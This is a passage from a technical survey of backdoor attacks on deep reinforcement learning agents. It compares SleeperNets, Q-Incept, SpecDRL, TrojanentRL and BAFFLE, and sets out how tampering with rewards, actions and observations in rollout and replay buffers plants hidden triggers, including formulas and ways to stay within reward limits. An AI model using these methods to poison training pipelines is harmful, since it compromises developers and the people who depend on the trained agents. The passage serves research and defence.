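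The second is that, for any policy, every trigger-free state has the same value in the altered task as in the original, so the best policies for those states are also the same. Because of the correction to the previous reward, the difference between a state's two values equals $\gamma$ times the average difference in the states that follow. The largest difference can therefore be no more than $\gamma$ times itself, which is possible only if it is zero.

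Both proofs assume that triggered observations never occur naturally. Otherwise the same observation would sometimes have a true reward and sometimes a false one. They also assume that the trigger turns different observations into different triggered ones, and that the attacker knows the value of every state under the current policy. Concluding that the trained agent will have the backdoor also requires assuming that training reaches an optimal policy, which PPO with a neural network does not guarantee.

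The practical attack departs from the theory in several ways. The attacker doesn't know the true values, so they use the return $G_t$ from the recorded episode instead. This is correct on average, but a single episode may have been unusually lucky or unlucky. The attack also has two settings that the theory lacks:

$$r_t = \pm c - \alpha\gamma G_{t+1}$$

The constant $c$ is positive for the target action and negative for the others, as in static poisoning. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much of the future reward to cancel, from none at 0 to all at 1. Large changes to the rewards strengthen the attack but can make it harder for the network to generalise, so Rathbun and colleagues tried several combinations of $c$ and $\alpha$ for each task.

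Clean return can also depart from the theorem, under which the attack leaves the ordinary task intact at any poisoning rate below 100%. In Highway Merge, the agent's clean return averaged only 77% of normal when 5% of observations carried the trigger, and varied widely between runs. A real network uses the same weights for triggered and ordinary observations, so training on one can change the agent's behaviour on the other.

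### How well dynamic rewards worked

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on PPO agents in six tasks: Breakout, Q\*bert, a car-racing game, Highway Merge, the Safety Car robot simulation and a Bitcoin trading simulator. They trained three agents for each setting. They chose most of the target actions to do damage. In the trading task, for example, the agent had to bet everything on a falling price, and the price data came from Bitcoin's boom years.

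| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL, hand-made trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Q\*bert | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |
| Car racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Highway Merge | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |

These are attack success rates at the best settings for each attack. The TrojDRL attacker could not override actions. Under SleeperNets, average clean return was at least 96.5% of normal in every task, although on Safety Car it varied by about 25 percentage points between runs.

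The attacker altered even fewer records than the budget allowed, because the program skipped poisoning whenever the current policy already responded to the trigger every time. This reduced the poisoning rate to 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% in the trading task. To know when to skip, the attacker has to test the policy during training. Malicious buffer code might have the access to do that, but someone who can only edit stored records would not.

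Cancelling the future made a large difference in the car-racing game, where the attack succeeded 22% to 23% of the time with $\alpha = 0$ and 97% to 100% with $\alpha = 1$. It wasn't needed on Breakout or Safety Car, where the attack succeeded every time even with $\alpha = 0$.

The results on Highway Merge are harder to explain. With $\alpha = 0$ and $c = 40$, SleeperNets still succeeded 100% of the time, while TrojDRL succeeded 57% of the time with the same constant and trigger budget. Something other than the cancellation must explain the difference. It may be the correction to the previous reward, which remains active when $\alpha$ is 0. Another possible explanation is that SleeperNets adds the trigger only after the episode, so the agent never acts on a triggered observation during training and never crashes because of one.

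### What happens when rewards have limits

A stored reward of −9 is easy to spot in a task where every real reward lies between 0 and 1. Q\*bert's rewards stay within that range, but when Rathbun and colleagues ran TrojDRL and SleeperNets on it without constraints, the attacks stored rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A simple range check on the records would flag these values.

Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range or rescale them, usually to keep learning stable. This weakens the attacks even if nobody is looking for them. In the two-action task, clipping to the range from 0 to 1 turns the −9 into 0, and does the same to any fixed penalty. The most the attacker can now do is store 1 for the target action and 0 for the honest one:

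- The target action is worth 1, since the episode ends.
- The honest action is worth $0 + 9 = 9$, since Prosper still follows.

Static and dynamic poisoning both fail in this task at any discount factor above 0.5, where the future reward that follows the honest action is worth more than 1.

Overriding the agent's actions doesn't make these attacks work. An attacker can force the agent to take the target action more often during training, as in the stronger version of TrojDRL. The agent then gets more examples of the target action, but each one still ends the episode with a total of 1, which strengthens the evidence that the action is bad.

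The protection depends on when the training program clips rewards. If it clips them after reading them from the buffer, it also clips the attacker's altered values. If it clips them as they leave the environment and then stores the results, an attacker who can edit the buffer makes changes after the clipping. A stored reward of −9 would then reach the learner unclipped, unless something else checked the range.

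### Changing which action the agent seems to have taken

The attacker can keep every reward within its natural limits if they also change the recorded action. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato call this adversarial inception and name their attack Q-Incept.

Suppose the agent was in Start, took the honest action, received 0 and went on to Prosper. After the episode, the attacker edits the record of that first step by adding the trigger to the observation, replacing the honest action with the target action, and raising the reward from 0 to 1. The attacker leaves the later records unchanged. The learner then trains on a record in which the agent observed the trigger, took the target action, received 1 and went on to Prosper. The target action appears to be worth $1 + 9 = 10$, while the honest action in the same triggered state is worth 9.

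| Alteration | Reward stored for target action | Reward stored for honest action | Value of target action | Value of honest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Static, $c = 5$ | 5 | −5 | 5 | 4 |
| Dynamic | 1 | −9 | 1 | 0 |
| Static or dynamic, limited to 0–1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Inception, limited to 0–1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The last two rows have the same rewards, but under inception the records pair the target action with the outcome of the honest action. This mismatch doesn't arise when an attacker overrides an action during play, because the agent then faces the real consequences of the new action. After training on the altered records, an agent that sees the trigger in Start takes the target action because the records linked it to a good outcome, but the episode ends instead.

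The theory behind inception describes an altered task in which the target action, taken in a triggered state, always leads where the best action would have led. The attacker then adds as large a bonus or penalty as the limits allow. If rewards must lie between $L$ and $U$, the true reward is $r$, and the previous step's reward is $\hat{r}$, the stored reward is

$$\tau = \begin{cases} \min\left[\,r + \dfrac{\hat{r} - L}{\gamma},\ U\right] & \text{if } a = a^{+} \\[2ex] \max\left[\,r - \dfrac{U - \hat{r}}{\gamma},\ L\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

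The previous reward limits the bonus because the attacker must again keep the change from affecting the value of the previous state. To do this, they subtract the discounted bonus from the previous reward, $\hat{r}$. The result must not fall below $L$ either, so the discounted bonus can be at most $\hat{r} - L$.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that the target action is then optimal in every triggered state, and that the altered task has the same optimal policies as the original in all trigger-free states. They assume, as before, that triggered observations never occur naturally and that the trigger can be inverted. The theorems again apply to a trained agent only if it reaches an optimal policy. The guarantee for trigger-free states is slightly weaker than in SleeperNets, where every policy keeps its value. Under inception, a poor policy can have a higher value in the altered task than in the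 original, because taking the target action in a triggered state leads to a better outcome than the policy would otherwise get.

The published proof of the first result omits the caps at $L$ and $U$. With the caps, the bonus or penalty may shrink to zero but can't change sign, so the target action still does at least as well as every other action, though it may only tie.

### From the theory to Q-Incept

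An attacker who edits finished episodes can't make the environment follow the best action. They can only look for steps where the agent already did something good and relabel those. For this they need to know how good each action was, so Q-Incept trains its own DQN value network on the unaltered experience while the victim trains. It then scores each step:

$$F(s, a) = \hat{Q}(s, a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q}(s', a')\right]$$

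The first term is the network's estimate for the action the agent took, and the second is an average over the states and actions the agent typically encounters. The attack mostly selects steps with scores far from zero and adds the trigger to them. If the score is positive, the attack also relabels the action as the target action. If the score is negative, it leaves the action unchanged, so that the agent associates the trigger and some other action with a bad outcome.

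The attack doesn't reproduce the theory exactly. It may select a step where the agent really did take the target action and did badly. The record then pairs the target action with a poor outcome, which works against the backdoor. This can't happen in the theoretical version.

Q-Incept also stores the full maximum or minimum reward, without checking whether the previous reward can offset the change. In the worked example, raising a reward from 0 to 1 requires lowering the previous one by 0.9. If the previous reward is already 0, it stays at 0, and the agent slightly overvalues the state before the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues found that this version succeeded more often than a direct implementation of $\tau$, with similar clean return.

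PPO's records also contain the probability of the stored action, so an attacker who relabels the action has to change the probability too for the false record to have its full effect. Suppose the agent took the original action with probability 0.9, while the current policy gives the target action a probability of 0.05 when the trigger is present. If the attacker changes only the action, the importance ratio starts at $0.05 / 0.9 \approx 0.06$ instead of 1, and a positive advantage has about one eighteenth of its normal effect on the weights.

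Running a second network takes time. On the researchers' machine, training on Q\*bert ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept and 1,038 under SleeperNets. Malicious buffer code could run the second network inside the training program. An attacker who can only tamper with records would have to run it elsewhere and finish before the learner reads the buffer.

### How well inception worked

Rathbun and colleagues compared the three attacks on seven tasks, training five PPO agents in each case. Each attack could store only rewards within the range it had observed so far. The new tasks were the Atari games Frogger and Pacman and CAGE-2, in which an agent defends a simulated computer network. In CAGE-2 and Safety Car, the trigger was an extra flag in the observation, so no ordinary observation could contain it. In the other tasks, it was a 6-by-6 checkerboard in the corner of the image.

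| Task | Steps with trigger | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Reward limits significantly weakened the older attacks in some games. All three still worked on Breakout, which fits the idea that single actions matter little in that game. SleeperNets failed completely in Frogger, where moving down at the wrong moment can lose the game at once. A larger budget didn't help, since SleeperNets had succeeded 46% of the time with triggers in only 0.1% of steps.

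Q-Incept's clean return was mostly similar to the other attacks'. The main exception was Pacman, where its agents averaged 583 and TrojDRL's averaged 671, but this difference is well within the spread between runs.

On CAGE-2, Q-Incept succeeded only 31% of the time with triggers in 0.5% of steps, but 100% of the time with triggers in 1.5%. Rathbun and colleagues are unsure why the task is difficult to attack. They suspect it is because the task has many actions and because the target action, doing nothing, is almost never a good choice for a network defender.

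Highway Merge was harder still. SleeperNets had succeeded every time on this task with unlimited rewards and triggers in 0.5% of steps. With limited rewards, Q-Incept needed twenty times as many triggers to reach a 62% success rate. All the rewards in the task are positive, so the attacker can't punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. Crashing ends the episode, so the target action loses the agent a lot of future reward. Agents also learn the task within 100,000 steps, which leaves the attacker's own network little time to learn which actions are good.

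To test this last explanation, Rathbun and colleagues gave the attack a value network they had fully trained in advance, and the attack's success rate rose to 93%. The weak result therefore came largely from poor value estimates, and an attacker who could train a value network on the task beforehand would do better.

Another experiment tested whether relabelling actions was responsible for the improvement. It ran Q-Incept on CAGE-2, with triggers in 1% of steps, keeping the attack's choice of steps and its rewards but leaving every action unchanged. The success rate fell from 93% to below 5%.

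This is strong evidence for CAGE-2, but the effect may be smaller in other tasks. The attack relied on relabelling most in CAGE-2, where the share of poisoned steps it relabelled rose to about 87% by the end of training. In most of the tasks, the share was about half. On Breakout, SleeperNets reached 100% attack success without relabelling anything.

### Making altered records fit together

A sequence of records can be inconsistent even if every reward in it stays within its limits. Under the Bellman equation, the value of a state should equal the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Changing a reward usually breaks this relationship, and a large enough discrepancy could expose the attack or disrupt what the agent learns about the ordinary task.

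*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces SpecDRL, an attack that tries to limit this discrepancy. Like SleeperNets and Q-Incept, it alters finished episodes. It adjusts the rewards so that the values stay within a small margin $\epsilon$ of satisfying the Bellman equation, and it bounds how much the total return can change. SleeperNets also preserves the values of ordinary states in theory, but it doesn't limit the size of the stored rewards.

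SleeperNets picks the steps to alter at random, whereas SpecDRL favours those with the most influence on learning. It estimates this influence from the remaining return and the temporal-difference error, the one-step prediction error $\delta_t$ that PPO uses to estimate advantages. SpecDRL also replaces the visible corner patch with a change spread along the directions in which observations are least sensitive, to make the trigger harder to see.

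In tests on 12 Atari games, SpecDRL succeeded almost every time, preserved the agents' ordinary performance and established the backdoor in fewer training steps. Atari games are a fairly easy test, though. In the inception study, Q-Incept reached 100% attack success on all four Atari games but had difficulty in CAGE-2 and Highway Merge. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* criticises research in this area more broadly for relying mostly on Atari-style games or simplified control tasks in which the attacker fully controls what the agent observes.

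## What happened when researchers replaced the rollout buffer?

A malicious buffer could in principle carry out most of the attacks in the previous section, since they work by altering observations, actions and rewards. Vyas and colleagues built one called TrojanentRL. They replaced the rollout buffer of an actor-critic training program, left the training script unchanged, and trained agents on six Atari games. When the trigger was present, the agents took the target action almost every time in three games and less than a third of the time in the other three.

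Vyas and colleagues released the study as a preprint in July 2025. AAAI, a large annual AI conference, published the final version in its proceedings in March 2026.

### Where the compromise begins

Vyas and colleagues base their account of the attack on SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security framework that maps the points at which someone could tamper with software before it reaches its users. They apply it to reinforcement learning in five stages:

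1. Source: a developer takes code or a trained model from a public repository such as GitHub or Hugging Face.
2. Components: the developer adds libraries, configuration files and wrappers, which are small programs that adapt an environment for training.
3. Build: the training program creates the network and trains its weights.
4. Packaging: the developer compresses the weights into a versioned file.
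5. Deployment: the developer tests the model in a simulator or a production system and puts it to use.

The researchers argue that an attacker can insert a backdoor when the developer sources a model, selects components or packages the result. An attacker would use TrojanentRL at the component stage and InfrectroRL, their attack on finished weights, during sourcing or packaging.

The researchers define the "point of infection" as the earliest compromised stage. For TrojanentRL, this is when the developer adds the buffer to the project, even though nothing goes wrong until training starts. An investigator who finds a backdoored model and checks only who had access to the training machine would therefore miss the stage where the compromise began.

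Vyas and colleagues list the earlier attacks TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets as attacks on the build stage, and TrojanentRL as an attack on a component. But all four alter experience during training. *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, lists TrojanentRL as a training attack too. It differs from the other three in when the attacker needs access. According to the thesis, that access ends once the corrupted library is in place.

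### What the altered buffer does

The malicious buffer has a detector that looks for a patch of white pixels in a corner of the image. When the detector finds the patch, a routine changes the reward to favour the target action. The buffer leaves records without the patch unchanged, so the agent still learns to play the game.

The rest of the training program works as usual. The developer gets a network with the layers they chose, and only its weights differ from those of a clean run.

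Vyas and colleagues write a model as $\mathcal{M}(\text{Arch}, \theta)$, where Arch is the architecture and $\theta$ the weights. They add a term $C$ for the components that the program uses only during training, such as the buffer. In slightly adapted form, the attack is:

$$\mathcal{M}(\text{Arch}, \theta)\ \ \xrightarrow{\ C\ \to\ C_b\ }\ \ \mathcal{M}(\text{Arch}, \theta_b)$$

Replacing the clean rollout buffer $C$ with a backdoored one, $C_b$, turns the model's weights $\theta$ into backdoored weights $\theta_b$. The architecture doesn't change, so reading the model's definition won't reveal the attack. Deleting the buffer after training won't remove the backdoor, because the backdoor is already in the weights.

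Architectural backdoors usually need an extra connection from the input image, which a reviewer might notice. Placing the backdoor in the rollout buffer also removes the need for this connection, because the buffer already receives the original images.

However, a deployed agent doesn't use the buffer, so the attacker needs another way to put the white patch into the agent's observations. In an experiment, a researcher can edit the image, but someone attacking a real robot would have to control part of what its camera sees or the software that handles the camera's images. The other backdoor attacks have the same requirement. The "reduced privileges" that Vyas and colleagues describe therefore apply only to planting the backdoor.

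### How they tested it

The attack targeted a 2017 actor-critic algorithm that Kiourti and colleagues had also attacked. The algorithm ran 32 copies of each game in parallel for 80 million steps in total, with a discount factor of 0.99. The attack poisoned 0.020% of samples in Pong (16,000) and 0.025% in each of the other five games (20,000). TrojDRL also used the higher rate.

Vyas and colleagues then tested the agents over 150 episodes and compared the results with those of TrojDRL and BadRL. Vyas concedes in the thesis that 150 episodes may seem few, but says this follows the practice of Cui and colleagues and amounts to more than 150,000 steps.

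That is enough to measure how one trained agent behaves, but not how much the result would change if the same attack ran again from a different random start. The paper doesn't report the spread between training runs. Rathbun and colleagues' repeated runs sometimes gave very different clean returns, so differences of a few points between the attacks below are little evidence that one works better than another.

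### How often the agents took the target action

| Game | TrojDRL | BadRL | TrojanentRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 98.9% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Seaquest | 99.5% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Beam Rider | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Breakout | 26.9% | 89.9% | 29.9% |
| Q\*bert | 32.9% | 49.8% | 31.3% |
| Space Invaders | 26.8% | 99.8% | 23.5% |

TrojanentRL's success rate is within 3.4 percentage points of TrojDRL's in every game. It is higher in one game, lower in four and the same in one. Vyas and colleagues describe their results on all three measures as "comparable or superior" to TrojDRL's, and attribute the improvement mainly to the buffer's trigger detector. However, success rates did not improve overall, and no experiment isolates the detector's effect.

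The two attacks should have similar effects because they tamper with experience in a similar way, at almost the same rate. Training doesn't depend on whether the buffer or some other piece of code altered a record, so moving the tampering into the buffer shouldn't change what the agent learns. On this reading, the experiment shows that a buffer can deliver an existing attack without making it stronger or weaker.

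The three low scores are close to chance. Random choice would give 25% in Breakout and about 17% in Q\*bert and Space Invaders, which have six actions each. A better baseline would be how often a cleanly trained agent takes the target action in normal play, but the paper doesn't give this figure or name the target action.

TrojDRL also did far worse in Vyas and colleagues' tests than in other studies. It succeeded 27% of the time on Breakout and 33% on Q\*bert, compared with at least 98% on the same two games in Rathbun and colleagues' *SleeperNets* tests and at least 98% in Kiourti and colleagues' own Atari tests.

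Some of the gap may come from how each group counted. Rathbun and colleagues added the trigger to recordings of clean episodes, while Vyas and colleagues counted actions in episodes that the trigger had already disrupted. Cui and colleagues also found TrojDRL weak in three of their four games, but they poisoned only about a tenth as many records. Vyas and colleagues' version of TrojDRL may not have been strong. If so, it was easy to match, and a better-tuned malicious buffer might do considerably better than TrojanentRL did.

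BadRL matched or beat TrojanentRL's success rate in every game, with a 76-point lead in Space Invaders. But Cui and colleagues assume the attacker can practise beforehand in a simulator of the victim's task. An attacker who publishes a general-purpose buffer may not know what that task will be. Vyas suggests that a modified library could use BadRL's methods, but leaves this to future work.

### How well the agents played

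The next table gives clean return and, in the last three columns, how far the return fell when the trigger appeared.

| Game | Clean return, TrojDRL | Clean return, BadRL | Clean return, TrojanentRL | Fall, TrojDRL | Fall, BadRL | Fall, TrojanentRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 99% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 76% | 92% | 76% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Beam Rider | 90% | 95% | 91% | 93% | 80% | 92% |
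| Breakout | 95% | 95% | 98% | 53% | 95% | 41% |
| Q\*bert | 78% | 76% | 90% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Space Invaders | 95% | 79% | 98% | 73% | 96% | 78% |

TrojanentRL did best on clean return, where it beat TrojDRL in five of the six games, though mostly by small margins. The exception was Seaquest, where the agent lost about a quarter of its normal return. A developer who knew what score to expect could notice a loss that large.

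TrojanentRL and TrojDRL each reach at least 85% on both success rate and clean return in two games, Pong and Beam Rider, while BadRL does so in four games.

In Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders, the trigger reduced the return of TrojanentRL's agents by between 41% and 78%, even though they rarely took the target action. This makes the falls in return harder to interpret. A few target actions at critical moments may have caused most of the loss, or the trigger may have pushed the agents towards other bad moves.

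The patch might also have confused the network for reasons unrelated to the poisoning. Showing it to a cleanly trained agent would test this, but Vyas and colleagues don't report doing so. Confusion seems unlikely in Breakout, where Kiourti and colleagues' clean agent played normally with a similar patch on the screen. The question is open for Q\*bert and Space Invaders.

### Is a low success rate an advantage?

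Vyas added the success rate to the study only after a reviewer at another conference asked for it, and argues in the thesis that it is the wrong measure to focus on. A self-driving car that behaves well almost all the time can still crash because of one wrong action, so the fall in return is a better guide to the harm. Vyas also argues that a low success rate may help the attacker, because an agent that repeats the same action whenever the trigger appears would stand out to investigators.

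The argument about harm is sound, within limits. Cui and colleagues also say that success rate alone is not enough to judge an attack on reinforcement learning, because one bad action can lead to a state from which the agent earns little reward.

The argument about stealth is weaker. TrojanentRL isn't designed to have a low success rate, and it reached more than 96% in three games. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion can show the trigger briefly at a chosen moment, but that works only if the agent responds reliably. With a success rate of 30%, the attacker can expect the agent to play worse but can't predict what it will do.

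### Who adds the trigger?

These games don't normally display a white patch in the corner, so something has to add it to thousands of training images. In the main text, Vyas and colleagues describe a buffer that detects the patch. In the appendix, they say that "the adversary" adds it, which sets off the reward routine, but they don't say where in the program this happens.

The rest of the study fits better with a buffer that adds the patch itself than with one that only detects it. The attacker in the thesis has no access after the library is installed, and a buffer that only detected patches couldn't keep to a fixed poisoning rate. The attacker would also have to control another part of the pipeline, such as the environment wrapper, which would undermine the claim that corrupting one component is enough. However, a buffer that adds the patch itself has little need for a detector, since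 it can record which images it changed.

The timing of the buffer's changes is also unclear. Vyas and colleagues write that the buffer alters observations before they reach the policy network. But in Stable-Baselines3, the agent chooses its action before the program stores the observation, so an altered observation would reach the network only during the update. For the agent to act on altered images, the buffer would have to sit between the environment and the policy, which is unusual for a store of past experience. TrojanentRL is an inner-loop attack like TrojDRL if the agent acts on the altered image. It works more like SleeperNets if the buffer adds the patch later, because the recorded action was then a response to the clean image.

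The descriptions also disagree about which fields the buffer changes:

| Where | Fields changed |
|---|---|
| Main text | Observations and rewards, with no direct change to actions |
| Comparison with other attacks | Observations, actions and rewards |
| Caption of the diagram in the appendix | Observations and actions |

The paper says the backdoored model is similar to the result of TrojDRL's weaker attack, but the thesis says the study used the stronger one. Only the stronger attack lets the attacker override actions.

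The training program could detect a buffer that rewrites actions by comparing the stored actions with the ones the agent chose, but this check would not catch a buffer that changes only observations and rewards.

### Conflicting accounts of the experiment

The main chapter of Vyas's thesis also describes the training differently from the published paper. It says the victim was a PPO agent in Stable-Baselines3, trained for 20 million steps with a poisoning rate of 0.03%. The thesis's appendix gives the same 80-million-step setup as the paper.

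The thesis reports results for Pong, Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. All twelve of TrojanentRL's scores match the published ones to two decimal places. The thesis and the published version describe different algorithms and training lengths, which would not produce identical scores, so at least one description must be wrong for these results. The published setup is safer to rely on because the thesis's appendix matches it, but relying on it means the study can't be counted as evidence about PPO.

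Some of the scores for the other attacks differ too. These are the falls in return for TrojDRL:

| Game | Published paper | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 53.13% | 3.13% |
| Q\*bert | 75.35% | 5.35% |
| Space Invaders | 72.63% | 32.63% |

Each pair differs only in its first digit, which suggests copying errors, but the differences change the conclusion. In the thesis's figures, TrojanentRL does far more damage than TrojDRL in all three games, and Vyas calls its effect "consistently higher" there. In the published figures, it does less damage than TrojDRL in Breakout and Q\*bert. BadRL's success rate on Q\*bert also differs, at 49.8% in the paper and 100% in the thesis.

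Rerunning the code would settle most of these questions, but the paper doesn't link to its code, and there seems to be no public release. Cui and colleagues do link to theirs.

### What Vyas and colleagues did not test

Vyas and colleagues say that developers rarely inspect replay buffers or rollout buffers, but they attacked only a rollout buffer, and with only one algorithm. That algorithm makes a single update from each batch of experience, so it doesn't need to store the probability of each action. PPO stores this probability. If a malicious buffer adds a trigger after the agent has acted, the stored probability no longer matches the stored observation, and the importance ratio may not start at 1. Rathbun and colleagues' success against PPO suggests that this mismatch wouldn't stop an attack, but it might weaken one or help an auditor find it.

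The choice of games also limits the results. Every task used images, where a patch can be placed in a corner. A buffer in a public library would also have to handle joint angles, prices or network traffic, and would need a trigger suited to each. Tasks outside Atari can be harder to attack, as Highway Merge was for Q-Incept.

The study tested two defences against InfrectroRL and TrojDRL, but not against TrojanentRL. Vyas explains that TrojanentRL was meant to show that the vulnerability exists. The paper nevertheless calls TrojanentRL "completely robust" against defences that retrain or fine-tune the model.

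That claim, like the abstract's statement that the backdoor "survives full model retraining", depends on the developer continuing to use the same malicious buffer. Retraining from scratch would then repeat the attack, and the results from the six games give some idea of how well it would work. Vyas and colleagues say the attack would survive both retraining and a change of network design, but they didn't test either.

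They support the assumption by saying that developers avoid modifying components because small changes can hurt performance. One of the two works they cite for this, Gu and Dao's 2023 paper on Mamba, presents a neural-network design for processing sequences and doesn't study how developers treat library code. Even if the assumption holds, a developer can replace the malicious buffer without editing the library's code, by installing a clean version before retraining.

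## Does it matter whether experience is discarded or reused?

PPO discards each rollout buffer after a few passes over it, while DQN may keep a record for a million steps. This difference matters most to an attacker who can only tamper with records, because it determines how long each change affects the agent. It matters less to an attacker who controls the buffer code, since that code stays in place for the whole run and can alter new data as it arrives. In a replay buffer, the code could leave the stored records clean and alter only the copies it sends to the learner.

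### How long one altered record lasts

Suppose PPO makes four passes over a buffer of 1,024 transitions, in minibatches of 256. That gives 16 weight updates, and each record contributes to four of them before the program discards it. An attacker who wants to alter 0.1% of the data has to change about one record in every buffer, and there are nearly 1,000 buffers per million steps. If the attacker loses access, the program discards the last altered records with the current buffer, and later training on clean data may weaken the backdoor.

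The average of eight uses per record in a replay buffer comes from the rate at which the learner draws them. In the Atari setup that *Prioritized Experience Replay* used as its baseline, the learner draws 32 transitions for every 4 new ones. If the buffer holds $N$ records, each record stays until $N$ new ones have arrived. During that time the learner makes $N/4$ updates, and a given record appears in each with an average frequency of $32/N$:

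$$\frac{N}{4} \times \frac{32}{N} = 8$$

The number of uses doesn't depend on the size of the buffer, so a larger buffer spreads the same eight uses over a longer period. (The 2013 version of DQN drew a minibatch after every step, which would give 32 uses.) With a million records, the eight uses are spread over 250,000 updates. The learner takes 31,250 updates on average to draw a given record for the first time, and it never draws about one record in 3,000.

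An attacker with brief access to this buffer could alter the 1,000 newest records and leave. The learner would then draw them about 8,000 times in total, with one appearing in roughly every 31 minibatches. The attacker also has much longer to make the change, since a record stays in the buffer for a million steps. Changing an older record has less effect, because the learner has already made some of that record's eight draws.

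Keeping experience for a long time can also work against the attacker. SleeperNets stores a reward that cancels the agent's expected future return, which changes as the agent improves. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent currently earns 4 from the next state onward, so the attacker stores $-0.9 \times 4 = -3.6$ for the honest action. If the agent later learns to earn 10 from that state, DQN's target value for the honest action becomes $-3.6 + 0.9 \times 10 = 5.4$, so the target action, worth 1 under this scheme, no longer looks better.

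The relabelled records in Q-Incept should stay effective for longer because they pair the target action with a good outcome, and DQN recalculates the value of that outcome each time it samples the record. DQN also stores no action probabilities, so a relabelled action doesn't produce the mismatched importance ratio that it can in PPO.

### How a false value spreads

DQN computes its targets from its own value estimates, a method called bootstrapping. An error in one state's value can therefore spread to earlier states whose records are unaltered.

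Suppose an agent can earn nothing in three consecutive states, A, B and C, but an attacker stores a reward of 10 for one action in C. After enough updates, the network's estimate of C's value reaches 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for a step from B to C is then $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Once the estimate for B reaches 9, the target for a step from A to B is 8.1. False rewards spread this way more easily than false penalties because the target uses the value of the best next action, so lowering the value of any other action doesn't change it.

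In DQN, the error moves back one step with each draw from the replay buffer. In PPO, it can move back many steps at once, because each advantage estimate is a weighted sum that includes later temporal-difference errors in the same buffer. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a false reward still has 54% of its weight in the advantage estimate ten steps earlier.

This spreading is mostly a problem for a backdoor. The attacker wants C to look different only when the trigger is present, but a false value in A or B could change how the agent plays without the trigger, so SleeperNets and Q-Incept also adjust the previous step's reward.

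A replay buffer may give the attacker another way to keep the false value from spreading to earlier observations. DQN's records include the next observation, so C appears both in its own record and at the end of B's. An attacker could add the trigger to the first copy and leave the second clean. The target for B would then use the value of C without the trigger, and the false value would reach B only if the network failed to distinguish the two versions. This wouldn't work in a buffer that saves memory by storing each observation once.

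Honest records can also correct the values of A, B and the ordinary version of C, but not the value of C with the trigger, because no honest record contains it.

### When the learner prefers surprising records

Prioritised replay draws some records more often than others. It gives each record a priority $u_i$, usually the size of its last prediction error $\delta_i$ plus a small constant, and draws record $i$ with probability

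$$\Pr(i) = \frac{u_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k u_k^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly the learner favours surprising records. At $\alpha = 0$, it draws all records equally often. *Prioritized Experience Replay* used 0.6 for this version of the method, so the learner draws a record with ten times the error of another $10^{0.6} \approx 4$ times as often. New records start with the highest priority, and the learner recalculates a record's priority each time it draws it.

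Drawing some records more often biases what the network learns. To correct for this, the learner multiplies each update by a weight:

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N \cdot \Pr(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

In the original experiments, $\beta$ rose from 0.4 to 1 during training. When $\beta$ is 0.4, the record with ten times the error is drawn four times as often, but each draw counts 0.57 times as much, so its net influence is about 2.3 times as large. When $\beta$ is 1, the weight fully cancels the extra draws. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula and a similar correction, so the method is still current.

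Prioritized replay should favor triggered records at first. In the two-action task, a network that ignores the trigger assigns the target action a value of 0, while an inception record gives it a target of 10, so the error is 10. If ordinary records have errors of about 0.1 by then, the learner draws the inception record $100^{0.6} \approx 16$ times as often as an ordinary one. However, the Atari experiments clipped errors to between −1 and 1, which would reduce this to about four times as often.

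The advantage should fade as the network learns the backdoor, because its errors on the altered records shrink. If later training weakens the backdoor, those errors will grow again, but the learner won't recompute them until it next draws the records. Prioritised replay might therefore help maintain a backdoor as well as speed up its learning. Altered records have less of an advantage early in training, when the network predicts everything badly.

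An attacker who edits an old record doesn't get the initial priority boost, because the record keeps its previous priority until the learner draws it. An attacker who can also write to the stored priorities could raise the record's priority directly.

These effects follow from the formula, but the experiments in *Prioritized Experience Replay* involved no attacks, so they don't show how large the effects would be in practice.

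### Buffers that outlast a training run

Developers can save a replay buffer to disk to resume training later or give a new agent a head start. Stable-Baselines3 supports this for its off-policy algorithms. Altered records in a saved buffer can affect a new network even if the developer has discarded the old weights and installed clean buffer code.

In an ordinary DQN run, new experience gradually replaces the loaded records. If the buffer was full and the altered records were spread evenly through it, the new learner would draw each one about four times on average before overwriting it. The new run might produce a weaker backdoor than the original, or none. A developer who reloads the same file for every experiment would start each one with the same altered records.

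When several learners share one store of experience, a single altered record can affect all of them. The attacker needs access to the store only once, but the trigger and target action have to make sense for every agent that uses the data.

### Training on a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains on a fixed dataset and collects no new experience. Nothing overwrites an altered record, so the agent can use it until training ends. The agent also can't discover by trial and error that a recorded reward was false.

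Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe BAFFLE as the first backdoor attack on offline reinforcement learning. The attacker publishes or alters a dataset but has no access to the environment or the victim's training program.

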